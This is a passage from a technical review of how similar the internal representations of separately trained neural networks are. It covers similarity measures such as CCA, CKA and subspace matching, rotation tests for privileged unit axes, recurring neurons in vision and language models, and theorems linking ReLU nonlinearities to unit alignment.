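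Guessing would succeed roughly one time in ten, so a score of 1.4% means that mean canonical correlation consistently matched layers incorrectly. This is probably because the network's layers differ in width and, by the theorem about wide layers, wider ones can match almost anything. Every measure did reasonably well on a Transformer whose layers all had the same width. The CCA measures' poor scores are therefore weak evidence that the convolutional networks had learned different things.

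The 99.3% figure shows only that a layer resembles its counterpart more than it resembles other layers, and the resemblance could still be modest. Mehrer and colleagues measured the size of the similarities and found large individual differences between networks with a closely related architecture trained on the same dataset. The two findings are compatible because the 99.3% depends only on how the similarities rank.

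To find which directions two networks share, Kornblith and colleagues also took the main directions of one network's image-similarity table and checked whether the other network's table acted on them in the same way. It did for the directions of largest variance, which were far fewer than the layer's dimensions. In the 64-unit layer just before the classifier, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, and there were ten classes. This fits Mehrer and colleagues' finding that networks agree on category centres but disagree within categories, since ten category centres span at most ten dimensions.

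### An exact test of shared subspaces

Wang and colleagues wanted to know which groups of units span the same space, and how small those groups can be. A group X in one network and a group Y in the other form a match if each unit in X lies close to the span of Y and each unit in Y lies close to the span of X. For a unit x with response list z_x, the condition is

dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε‖z_x‖,

with a tolerance ε that the researcher chooses. Squaring both sides shows what the tolerance means. The part of the unit's activity that Y can't reproduce may make up at most ε² of its total squared length. At ε = 0.5, for example, Y has to reproduce at least 75%.

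The union of two matches is also a match, so every pair of layers has a single largest match, called the maximum match. The algorithm finds it by starting with all the units in both layers and removing any that fail the condition. Each removal shrinks the space available for reproducing the other network's units, so the algorithm repeats the check until no units fail. The similarity score is the share of units remaining.

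A simple match is one that can't be built from smaller matches. If many simple matches contain one unit from each network, the networks match unit by unit. In the wheels-and-faces example, the units of A match those of B only as a pair, so the simple match has two units from each network. Simple matches can also overlap. Suppose both networks have a wheel unit, and the first also has a face unit while the second has a unit that adds wheels and faces. The wheel units match by themselves. The other two units match only when the wheel units are included, because getting faces from the second network's mixed unit requires subtracting its wheel unit.

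Wang and colleagues trained five copies each of several VGG and ResNet networks, two standard families of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the maximum match contained very few units, and in deep networks it was almost empty. Layers near the input had higher scores, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the shared input and the small number of weights in each early filter. Layers near the output sometimes had higher scores too, because two accurate networks must give similar answers, so the layers that directly produce those answers must also be similar. Even there, the algorithm found few small simple matches, and Wang and colleagues concluded that almost no single unit or small group of units learns the same thing in two networks.

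They end their paper by asking whether this means that the networks really learn different representations or that subspace matching is the wrong way to compare them.

### Why the two methods disagree

By 2019, readers could find support for either view, and they have even disagreed about the same paper. Lu and colleagues cite the SVCCA work as evidence of strong similarity across seeds, while Kornblith and colleagues cite it and work by Wang and colleagues as suggesting little similarity in intermediate layers.

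The measures differ in which changes to a layer leave the score the same and in which directions they weight most heavily. Reordering the units or rescaling the whole layer doesn't affect any of them.

| Measure | Unchanged if one layer is rotated? | Unchanged under any invertible linear map? | What counts most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | All directions equally |
| SVCCA | Yes | Only if the first step keeps the same subspace | All remaining directions equally |
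| Projection-weighted CCA | No | No | Directions that account for much of the first layer's activity |
| RSA | Yes with Euclidean distance, not exactly with correlation distance | No | Directions that separate images widely |
| Linear CKA | Yes | No | Directions of high variance |
| Maximum match | Only in special cases | Only in special cases | Units that the other layer can reproduce almost completely |

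The last row may be surprising because the method compares subspaces, and rotating a layer doesn't change the space it spans. If two layers span the same space, every unit still matches after a rotation. But rotation can change the score when the layers share only part of their space. Suppose one network has units f1 and f2 and the other has f1 and f3. The two f1 units match, which gives a score of 0.5. Rotating the second layer by 45 degrees changes its units to (f1 + f3)/√2 and (f1 − f3)/√2. Each is now half f3, which the first network can't reproduce. At a tolerance of 0.5, neither unit matches, so the first network's units have nothing left to match and the score falls to 0. Mean CCA and CKA are both 0.5 before and after the rotation.

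The scores can differ widely, as a larger example shows. Suppose two layers of 100 units share ten features, spread evenly over the units. Half of each unit's variance comes from these features, and the other half is unique to that unit. With many images, linear CKA is 0.77, the second layer explains about 45% of the variance in the first, and the mean canonical correlation is 0.09. The maximum match is empty for any tolerance below about 0.74. If the layers share one feature instead of ten, with the same split of variance, CKA rises to 0.97, but the maximum match is still empty for any tolerance below about 0.71.

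The two results are therefore compatible. The CKA study shows that layers at the same depth arrange images similarly along a few directions of high variance. Wang and colleagues show that most units also carry activity that the same layer of another network can't reproduce to within the tolerance. Both results would hold if a fairly small shared space sat inside a larger one that depends on the seed, and the ten shared dimensions in the 64-unit layer also suggest this. Similarity scores alone can't show whether the rest of the larger space consists of seed-specific features or of variation that the network hardly uses.

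### Can one network use another's activity?

Model stitching tests whether the shared part is enough for the network to do its job. The researcher takes the layers of network A up to some depth, connects them to the later layers of network B, and puts a small trainable map S between them:

stitched(x) = B_late(S(A_early(x))).

The weights of A and B stay fixed, and only S is trained. If the stitched network is nearly as accurate as B, then A's activity contains what B's later layers need, in a form that a simple map can extract.

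Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined networks of the same architecture, trained in different ways, at intermediate layers. Lu and colleagues report that this caused very little loss of accuracy. They also report that Csiszárik and colleagues, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), closely matched the inner layers of convolutional networks with different seeds using a single affine map. So one network's layers can use another network's activity even when few of their individual units closely match.

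This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it tests how the later layers use the activity. But if S learns from the correct labels, it only has to pass on enough information for B to classify the image correctly. Raghu and colleagues' result suggests that this may be very little, at least in late layers, where 25 directions preserved almost all the accuracy of 512 units. S could also learn to map A's evidence for "dog" onto whichever direction B's later layers use as evidence for dogs, even if B normally builds that evidence from different features. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* also fits S by least squares to reproduce B's own activity, which is a stricter test because producing the right label is no longer enough.

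### How much similarity is chance?

Since 2024, some researchers have asked how high these scores would be for layers that have nothing to do with each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the answer is often well above zero. Take two independent layers with d_x and d_y units, all uncorrelated and with variance 1, and record their responses to n images. The true covariance between any two units is zero, but the measured covariances fluctuate around zero, and their squares add up to

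d_x d_y / (n − 1)

on average. CKA has this sum of squares in its numerator. For two layers of d such units, its chance value works out at about d/(n + d). That is 0.33 for 512 units and 1,024 images, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many units as images. Units in real layers are correlated, which usually makes the chance value lower, but it still tends to grow with width.

Searching for the best pair of layers inflates the score further. Two networks with 50 layers each offer 2,500 pairs, and the highest of 2,500 chance scores will exceed their average. Gröger and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most an amount proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of pairs.

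To correct for both effects, they shuffle the images for one network, so that its response to a dog may end up paired with the other network's response to a truck. They compute the similarity again and repeat this 200 times or so. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

s_cal = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a τ of 0.35 gives a corrected score of 0.38. If the researcher reports only the best score among many layer pairs, each shuffle has to apply to all the layers at once, and τ comes from the best-scoring shuffled pair. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure. For CKA, the results closely agree with those of an earlier, algebraically derived correction in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

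Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to a well-known claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. They also measured local agreement by counting how many of a given image's ten nearest neighbours the two models have in common. Chance agreement is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the models' width, and the correlation between local agreement and ability stayed near 0.85. As ability rose, the models agreed more on which images are neighbours, but not on how far apart the images are.

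The result comes from pairs of very different models, so it doesn't carry over directly to networks that differ only in seed, but it does cast doubt on an older finding. Kornblith and colleagues reported that CKA between seeds rises towards 1 as layers get wider, and said that Morcos and colleagues had found the same trend with their measure. Chance similarity also rises with width if the number of images is fixed, so we can't tell from raw scores how much of the trend is real. The 99.3% success rate in finding corresponding layers is less affected by this problem, because chance alone would give wide layers higher scores than narrow ones but wouldn't pick out the layer at the right depth.

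The correction also does not separate what networks learn from what they have in common before training. Shuffling breaks the link between the two networks' responses to the same image, so the corrected score measures any similarity that depends on seeing the same images. Untrained networks have some of this similarity too. Wang and colleagues found some similarity between two untrained networks, and *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) found that the overlap in neighbours between untrained vision models predicts their overlap after training, with a correlation of 0.69 across 21 pairs of model families. Showing that training made two networks alike therefore requires comparing them with untrained networks as well as with shuffled images. Kornblith and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and found much lower CKA between them than between trained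 networks.

### What remains after alignment

The other recent line of work concerns the differences that remain after two networks have been aligned as well as possible. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) chose a case where very little difference should remain. They trained five copies of a fully connected network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, until the networks reached neural collapse. In this state, the last hidden layer places all images of a digit at nearly the same point and spaces the ten points evenly, so the networks' geometry should be almost identical apart from a rotation.

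For each pair, Truong and Phan found the rotation Q that minimises ‖X_B Q − X_A‖, which brings network B's activity as close as possible to network A's. Even in this favourable case, a reconstruction error of about 13% remained. They then used Q to transfer B's final classifier into A's coordinates and applied it to A's activity. They averaged the class scores over the images of each digit and treated the resulting ten-by-ten table as B's fingerprint.

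To test whether the fingerprint was more than noise, they computed it twice, from two separate sets of 1,000 images, and subtracted the average over all the networks that could have supplied the classifier. They then tried to identify from the second fingerprint which network had supplied the classifier, and were right for all 20 ordered pairs of networks. The p-value was 0.0083, or 1 in 120, the lowest possible with five networks because five labels have only 120 orderings.

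So networks with different seeds can differ in a stable way even where theory predicts almost the same geometry. But a very small fingerprint can still identify a network reliably, so correct identification doesn't show that the difference is large. Truong and Phan also allowed only rotations when aligning networks. If one network stretches a direction that another compresses, a rotation can't remove the difference, though a general linear map would, and it may show up in the fingerprint. The fingerprints could therefore come from the same features at different strengths, without any seed-specific features.

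## Do single units recur from network to network?

Because CKA and mean CCA ignore the direction of a layer's axes, they can't show whether two networks have any similar units. Khosla and Williams framed the question as a choice between two hypotheses. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, networks with different starting weights arrive at units with similar tuning. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, they arrive at similar activity spaces, but each network's axes point in random directions within its space. If the basis converges, most networks that represent wheels and faces should have a wheel unit and a face unit, whereas with an arbitrary basis each network should have its own mixtures of the two.

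Researchers often call special axes "privileged", but they mean different things by the word. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a layer has a privileged basis if its design encourages features to line up with units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers which changes to a layer's activity leave a single network's accuracy the same. In comparisons between networks, axes count as privileged if they match another network's axes better than randomly rotated ones do.

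### Matching layers of different sizes

Khosla and Williams started from one-to-one matching. Let X hold the responses of N units in one network to a set of images, with one column xᵢ per unit, and let Y hold the responses of N units in another network. The one-to-one matching distance is

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YP‖,

where P can be any permutation matrix. If every column has mean zero and length 1, a matched pair adds

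‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² = 2 − 2rᵢⱼ

to the squared distance, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two units. The shortest distance therefore comes from the pairing with the highest total correlation, which is the pairing that Li and colleagues looked for in 2015.

No computer can try all N! permutations of a large layer, so Khosla and Williams describe the pairing as a transport problem. Each unit in X is like a warehouse with one tonne of goods, and each unit in Y is like a shop that needs one tonne. Pᵢⱼ is the amount sent from warehouse i to shop j, and a warehouse may divide its goods between several shops. The total to maximise, Σ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ, is linear in these amounts, so there is a maximum at a corner of the set of allowed plans. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the corners of this set are exactly the permutation matrices. Allowing divided deliveries therefore leaves the maximum unchanged and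 lets a computer find a best pairing quickly by linear programming.

If the layers differ in size, some deliveries have to be divided. With N_x units in one layer and N_y in the other, each warehouse holds 1/N_x of the goods and each shop needs 1/N_y, so supply and demand both add up to 1. The soft matching score is

s(X, Y) = max Σ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ

over all plans that respect these limits. For layers of equal size, it is simply the average correlation after the best one-to-one matching. For an unequal case, suppose that X has two uncorrelated units and Y has copies of both, plus a third unit that correlates with neither. Each unit in X has a weight of 1/2 to give away, but its copy can accept only 1/3. The remaining 1/6 has to go to the third unit, where it earns nothing, so the score is 2/3.

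Khosla and Williams use three small networks to show why semi-matching, which lets units share a partner, can mislead. X and Y have three units each, and no unit in X resembles any unit in Y. Z has six units, which are copies of the three in X and the three in Y. Semi-matching gives X and Z a score of 1, because every unit in X has a copy in Z, and gives Y and Z a score of 1 for the same reason. The score between X and Y is 0, though someone who saw only the other two scores would probably conclude that X and Y are alike. Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5, because each unit in X has a weight of 1/3 and its copy in Z has a weight of 1/6, so only half of X's weight can be matched to copies.

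Semi-matching also depends on the direction of the comparison. When units in Z are matched to units in X, three of the six have a copy and three have nothing similar, so the score drops from 1 to 0.5. This asymmetry raises scores most when the comparison is made to a wide layer, which contains so many candidates that almost any unit has a match.

Soft matching avoids these problems but penalises Z for its extra units, even though Z contains everything in X. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) recommends semi-matching for systems of different sizes because it lets surplus units in the larger one go unmatched. Semi-matching is better for testing whether one network contains another's units, and soft matching is better for testing whether two networks have the same units in the same proportions.

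### Turning the axes step by step

Arbitrary axes can also reach a high matching score, so Khosla and Williams rotated one network's axes and recorded how the score changed. They drew a random rotation Q and computed its fractional powers,

Q^α = exp(α log Q).

The axes stay where they are at α = 0, rotate fully at α = 1, and rotate partway for values in between. Khosla and Williams then computed s(XQ^α, Y) for increasing α.

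Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, a random rotation should not change the match score on average, because the axes of X already differ from those of Y by a random rotation, and a second one only replaces one random arrangement with another. If the units correspond, rotation should make the match worse. Suppose we compare a network that has separate wheel and face units with an exact copy of itself. Rotating the copy's axes by an angle θ gives each unit a correlation of cos θ with its original, so the score falls from 1 to 0.87 at 30 degrees and 0.71 at 45 degrees.

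Khosla and Williams compared ResNet20 networks (small ResNets with 20 layers) trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. In both an early and a late convolutional layer, the score was highest with the original axes and fell gradually as the rotation increased. They found the same decline when they compared a ResNet20 with a VGG16, and when they compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These results count against the arbitrary basis hypothesis, although Khosla and Williams claim only that the axes align "at above-chance levels".

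However, the score can fall even if units don't correspond one to one. Suppose that every unit in both networks responds slightly more strongly to high-contrast images, so that any unit in one network has a correlation of 0.2 with any unit in the other, and that the networks have nothing else in common. Every possible matching then scores 0.2. A random rotation replaces each unit in the first network with a sum that has both positive and negative weights, so about half of the new units respond less strongly to high contrast. The positive and negative correlations roughly cancel, and the score falls to about 0. Pairing the original units at random and computing the average correlation would show how much of the decline has this cause.

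### How much freedom the mapping needs

Kapoor and colleagues (2025) ran the rotation test on larger networks while comparing three kinds of mapping between layers. Linear regression allows any linear map, Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections of the activity, and permutation allows only reordering of the units. The researchers trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks on ImageNet from different seeds. They used only the activation at the centre of each convolutional channel's map, and they scored the mappings by cross-validation so that overfitting to one set of images could not raise the score.

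Linear regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes analysis, so letting the map stretch some directions and compress others adds little. Two networks' activities differ mostly by a rotation. The permutation scores were clearly lower, so some of the agreement between two networks appears only when the map can mix units, as in the example of wheels and faces.

All three scores were highest in the first layers and declined with depth. Li and colleagues had found a partial recovery in the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet copies, but these scores did not recover. Kapoor and colleagues say that alignment in deep layers stayed above 0.5. This can only be true of the more flexible mappings, because the permutation score fell to between 0.20 and 0.29 in each network's worst layer.

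The table gives the lowest and highest permutation scores among the layers of each ImageNet network, before and after a random rotation. The last two columns give the smallest and largest change in any layer, for networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Original axes | Rotated axes | Change, ImageNet | Change, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 | 10% to 202% | 6% to 51% |
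| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 | 3% to 181% | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 | 22% to 81% | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 | 42% to 90% | 2% to 35% |

Kapoor and colleagues call these percentages drops, but a positive score can't drop by 202% and stay positive. The percentages make sense as how much higher the original score is than the rotated one. If so, the original axes score about three times as high as rotated axes in one ResNet18 layer, but only 3% higher in one ResNet50 layer. On CIFAR-100, at least one ResNet50 layer matched slightly better after the rotation. The original axes therefore commonly match better, but their advantage varies widely across layers, which a single average would hide.

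The result also holds for networks trained without category labels. Kapoor and colleagues trained two ResNet50 networks with Momentum Contrast, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image. Rotation lowered the average permutation score across the networks' layers by 14.87%.

### Transformers

The test gave a different result for vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. Kapoor and colleagues trained several copies of one such network, ViT-B/16, from different seeds. At each layer, they compared the copies using a single vector that collects information from all the patches for the final classification. Rotating this vector's axes made no statistically detectable difference to the permutation score, although the copies had similar geometry according to their Procrustes scores. The arbitrary basis hypothesis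 predicts this result.

The conclusion may not extend to every unit in a vision Transformer. Each layer also contains units that apply a nonlinear function to their own input, as units in a convolutional network do, and Kapoor and colleagues didn't test these separately. How much the nonlinearity matters depends on why training would align units.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a weak preference can survive even without such a function. The researchers ran the rotation test on the residual stream of 12 language models, the running vector to which each layer of a Transformer adds its output. For each unit in one model, they picked the unit in the other with the highest absolute correlation, then measured the correlation on new sentences. Because they matched on absolute values, a unit could still be matched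 after a rotation reversed its sign, so their result is less open to the objection about contrast.

The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. Two copies of the same model with different seeds matched better than any other pair, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for the others. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the highest possible score, and the original axes scored far below it. They call the original axes "partially canonical" because these axes are neither arbitrary nor close to the best available.

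### Training time and unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues also tracked agreement between vision networks during training. Most of the increase came within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), long before accuracy stopped improving. They found the same pattern when they compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones. They inferred that shared input statistics, architecture and early training dynamics contribute more to this agreement than the final solution to the task does. But one epoch on ImageNet covers more than a million images, so networks can learn a lot in that time, and they did not measure when in the first epoch the increase happens.

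These measurements used Procrustes analysis, which ignores the direction of the axes, so they show when networks come to arrange images alike but not when their units come to respond alike. In language models, the two may happen at different times. Kapoor and colleagues found that the Procrustes score between copies of a Pythia language model peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then levelled off or fell slightly. De Varda and colleagues tracked the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones in the same family of models. This advantage averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end, with the largest increase after roughly 60 billion tokens. If vision networks behave similarly, their units could continue to align long after the first epoch.

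Kapoor and colleagues tested how agreement changes on unfamiliar images by showing the ImageNet networks 17 altered sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes, and images with inverted colours or added noise. The first layers of two networks agreed about as well on these as on ordinary photographs. Deeper layers agreed less, and the decline was larger for the image sets that the networks classified less accurately. They again used Procrustes analysis, so the decline may involve the whole arrangement of images rather than particular units. Still, the decline shows that a claim that two networks represent the same things applies only to the kinds of images used to compare them.

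### Leaving some units without a partner

Soft matching has to find a partner for all of a layer's units, including any that only one network has. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, dropped this requirement. In their version, the plan delivers only a fraction s of the total weight:

Σ Pᵢⱼ = s, with row sums of at most 1/N_x and column sums of at most 1/N_y.

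If s is below 1, the best plan leaves out the units that match worst. To choose s, they plot the plan's cost against the fraction left out and look for the bend in the curve, beyond which leaving out more units lowers the cost much less. They describe this rule as a heuristic, and it fails if the curve has no clear bend.

In a simulation, forcing every unit to have a partner changed which of two networks scored as closer to a 100-unit reference network. The first network had counterparts for all 100 units, plus 60 units of pure noise. The second had 100 units, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference. Ordinary soft matching scored the second higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because it had to match the first network's noise units. Partial matching scored the first higher, 0.715 to 0.645.

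Kapoor, Williams and Khosla then compared two ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. For some units, they generated the artificial image that most excited each one. Pairs from the best-matched 10% had almost identical images, while pairs from the worst-matched 10% had visibly different ones. A general response to contrast could not produce this result, so at least some units in the two networks detect the same pattern.

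They also repeated the rotation test on smaller and smaller groups of well-matched units. Rotation lowered the score in every layer and for every group, including the best-matched one, so the effect doesn't come entirely from poorly matched units. The test doesn't measure how large the well-matched group is, because the researchers chose s at each step.

### The same test on brains

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) extended the question to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found consistent axes between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense, such as vision. Training did not assign meanings to particular units in the artificial networks, so the agreement must come from something else.

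According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes of convolutional networks and of human sensory areas are also much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models. This is stronger evidence than a gap between original and rotated axes because it compares the result with a ceiling as well as with chance. However, a score can be close to this ceiling and still be low if no rotation aligns the two systems well.

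For the human brain, much of this evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) compared four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Soft matching of their voxels scored nearly as high as Procrustes analysis, so rotating the axes could add little. But a voxel contains a very large number of neurons, and its response depends on which neurons lie close together. People could have similar voxels because their brains arrange neurons in similar ways, even if no neuron in one brain had a counterpart in another. The result therefore supports shared axes for voxels, but it isn't direct evidence about single neurons.

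Comparing axes can also distinguish between models that score equally on looser measures. Khosla and Williams used linear regression on four networks to predict responses in three of the brain's visual pathways. The networks all did about equally well, and their ranking was similar in every pathway. With soft matching, all four networks fitted the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than the other two, and the convolutional networks fitted it better than the Transformers. Yamins and Nayebi ask whether a good model of the brain should have to match it at the level of single units.

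### Curve detectors and Rosetta Neurons

Other researchers identified individual units that recur in many networks, rather than measuring whole layers. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, form in different networks and for different tasks, a claim they called universality. Their best-known example is the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved edges of a particular orientation. They found such units in several image classifiers with different designs, including AlexNet and VGG19.

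Curve detectors appear in networks of different designs, which is hard to explain if axes are arbitrary. But Khosla and Williams describe such reports as anecdotal, and add that most hidden units have no recognisable meaning. Someone looking for curve detectors will notice the networks that have them and the units that fit the description. This method can't show what share of a layer's units recur, and it misses units that recur but respond to something people have no name for.

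In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) replaced recognition by eye with an automatic search across image classifiers, networks trained without labels and image generators. They compared units' activity maps for the same images, and paired two units only if each was among the other's closest matches. This mutual requirement avoids the error in the three-network example, in which a wide layer seems to match everything. Lu and colleagues summarise the result as a set of units that reliably emerge across architectures, training methods and tasks.

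Such a search provides good evidence that some units recur under very different conditions, which comparisons between seeds can't provide. But it produces a list of successful matches, and the length of that list depends on how strict the matching criterion is. Even a long list can cover only a small part of a network with many thousands of units.

### How many units recur?

Reports that units align "above chance" are easily read as reports that most units recur. The rotation test supports only the first statement. To see the difference, let n be a layer's score with its original axes and b its score after rotation. Suppose that a share p of the units match perfectly and that the rest match only as well as rotated units do. Then

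n = p + (1 − p)b, so p = (n − b)/(1 − b).

For the language models, with scores of 0.27 and 0.25, p is about 3%. For vision networks, p varies greatly. It is about 6% in ResNet18 if the lowest scores in the table come from the same layer, and about 54% in VGG19 if the highest scores do. The formula describes only one possible case, and a layer in which every unit matched slightly better than chance could have the same two scores. Researchers need the whole distribution of correlations, not just the average, to tell these cases apart.

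Statistical significance doesn't show how large an effect is, because it mainly reflects how consistent the effect is. In the language models, the original axes scored higher than rotated axes in all 12 pairs. The p-value was 0.0005, the lowest that de Varda and colleagues' test can produce with 12 pairs, but the average difference in correlation was only 0.021.

Fewer studies count recurring units directly. Li and colleagues counted the units with a partner above a correlation of 0.5, but without a rotated baseline. Outside vision, Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently activated on the same inputs across models. These neurons were inside the layers, whereas de Varda and colleagues tested the residual stream.

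The GPT-2 figure shows how few units may recur even in networks that share their architecture and training data. It can't be used as an estimate for vision networks, whose early layers agree far more closely. In a deep convolutional layer with a matching score of 0.2 or 0.3, though, a unit picked at random probably has no close counterpart in another run, even if the layer as a whole passes the rotation test.

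## Why would training make single units agree?

Rotation tests show that the units of separately trained convolutional networks often match better than arbitrary axes would. It is not obvious why this happens, because training rewards good outputs and not any particular division of work between units. The most developed explanation starts from the fact that each layer applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately.

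### What a rotation does to two units

A unit's preactivation is its weighted sum of inputs plus its offset, before the nonlinear function σ is applied. Suppose two units have preactivations z = (3, −1) for some image. The ReLU turns these into (3, 0). Swapping the preactivations before applying the ReLU gives (0, 3), and doubling them gives (6, 0). Swapping or doubling the ReLU's output gives the same results, so both operations commute with the ReLU. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) points out that reordering also commutes with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

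Suppose we mix the two units as in the wheels-and-faces example, into (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The preactivations become (1.41, 2.83), and the ReLU doesn't change them because both are positive. If we apply the ReLU first and then mix, we get (2.12, 2.12).

In a network without nonlinear functions, the next layer could undo the mixing. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the example f(x) = xW₁W₂, where a rotation after W₁ disappears if W₂ begins with the reverse rotation. This no longer works with a ReLU in between. For a second image with z = (3, −2), the original units again output (3, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for both images. The mixed units output (1.41, 2.83) for the first image and (0.71, 3.54) for the second. No set of weights can turn the single output (3, 0) into both of these, so the mixed layer computes something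 that the original layer can't.

According to the primer, a unit-wise nonlinearity makes single units more likely to be meaningful. But this argument only covers one network. Two networks could each depend on their own axes and still represent different features along them, so to explain why their units agree, we also need a reason for the task to favour particular axes.

### Hard tasks and used units

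In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a reason why training would make single units agree, which they called the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and the more alike those networks are likely to be. Yamins and Nayebi turned this idea into theorems about networks that use ReLU or softplus, the smooth function log(1 + eᵗ).

They apply linear and axis alignment to preactivations, so linear alignment between networks A and B at a layer means that

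z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

for every image x, where the map never merges two different patterns of activity into one. For axis alignment, each unit in B must also be a constant multiple of its partner in A.

The theorems apply only to units that the task uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if some images make its preactivation positive and others make it negative, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. A unit that is positive for every image passes its input on unchanged, and one that is negative for every image outputs zero, so neither needs a nonlinearity. Copies of a unit, including rescaled ones, count once because a single unit could replace them. For example, vσ(g) + wσ(2g) equals (v + 2w)σ(g).

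Let m be the smallest number of used units in a layer with which any network of the same general design can reach a given loss (the error that training minimises). Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of the task's difficulty. Their main theorem assumes that A and B have exact linear alignment at two successive layers and that the units they count are used and distinct. Every used unit in the first of these layers of A then has its own partner in B. Since A needs at least m used units to reach the loss, a layer with d units satisfies

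aligned share ≥ m/d.

If the task requires at least 200 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 20% of A's units must have exact partners. If A uses 600 units, all 600 have exact partners by the theorem. The 20% bound is lower only because it is based on the minimum number of units any network needs for the task. Both units in a matched pair may still respond to the same mixture of features, which superposition would encourage.

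### Why a linear map can't remove a kink

The proof relies on the ReLU's kink at zero, where the slope changes from 0 to 1. Suppose we vary A's preactivations smoothly and record the preactivations in A's next layer. Whenever the preactivation of a used unit j passes through zero, the next layer's response changes slope, and j's outgoing weights determine the size of the change.

B's preactivations are a linear function of A's, so we can also plot B's next layer against A's preactivations. By assumption, B's next layer is a one-to-one linear function of A's next layer. Such a function can't remove a kink, so B's next layer must have a kink wherever A's does. But B's next layer has kinks only where one of B's own units passes through zero. Some unit i in B must therefore pass through zero exactly where unit j in A does. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of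 each other, so unit i is a rescaled copy of unit j.

With two units, we can picture the next layer's response as a folded sheet of paper. If A has separate wheel and face units, the folds form a plus sign, along z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. If B has the 45-degree mixtures, the folds form an X, along z₁ + z₂ = 0 and z₁ − z₂ = 0. Stretching or tilting the response doesn't move the folds, so the networks can't have perfect linear alignment at the next layer, even though they have it before the ReLU.

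For ReLU, the constant relating two partners may in principle be negative. One unit is then active when the other is silent, so comparing their activations would miss the match. Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar theorem for softplus, which has no kink, from the way each unit bends the response. For softplus, the constant is always 1.

### Networks that agree only approximately

Real networks never have exact linear alignment, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. If e₁ and e₂ are the typical errors of the linear maps at the two layers, then

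aligned share ≥ m/d − (‖W‖e₁ + e₂)² / (κ²d).

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which B's weights between the two layers can stretch a vector. The positive constant κ depends on the family of networks and on how close a match has to be to count. In the example with m = 200 and d = 1,000, a combined error ‖W‖e₁ + e₂ of 10κ halves the guarantee to 10%, and an error of about 14κ removes it.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that κ is positive but don't calculate it for any architecture. Their result shows that networks that are similar enough must have matching units, but we can't yet use it to check whether two particular vision networks are similar enough.

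### Agreement that opens and closes like a zip

The theorem assumes linear alignment at successive layers. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, measured how closely networks with different seeds meet this condition. They took an AlexNet that had served as a model of the mouse visual cortex, replaced its ReLUs with softplus functions followed by random noise, and trained several copies on 64 × 64 pixel images without category labels. They then recorded the copies' responses to 10,000 ImageNet images, fitted linear maps between copies on 80% of the images, and tested the maps on the rest.

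A linear map predicted one copy's units from another's very well before each nonlinearity but only moderately well after it, especially in the intermediate layers. The copies agreed closely again at the next layer's preactivations. Thobani and colleagues call this pattern "zippering".

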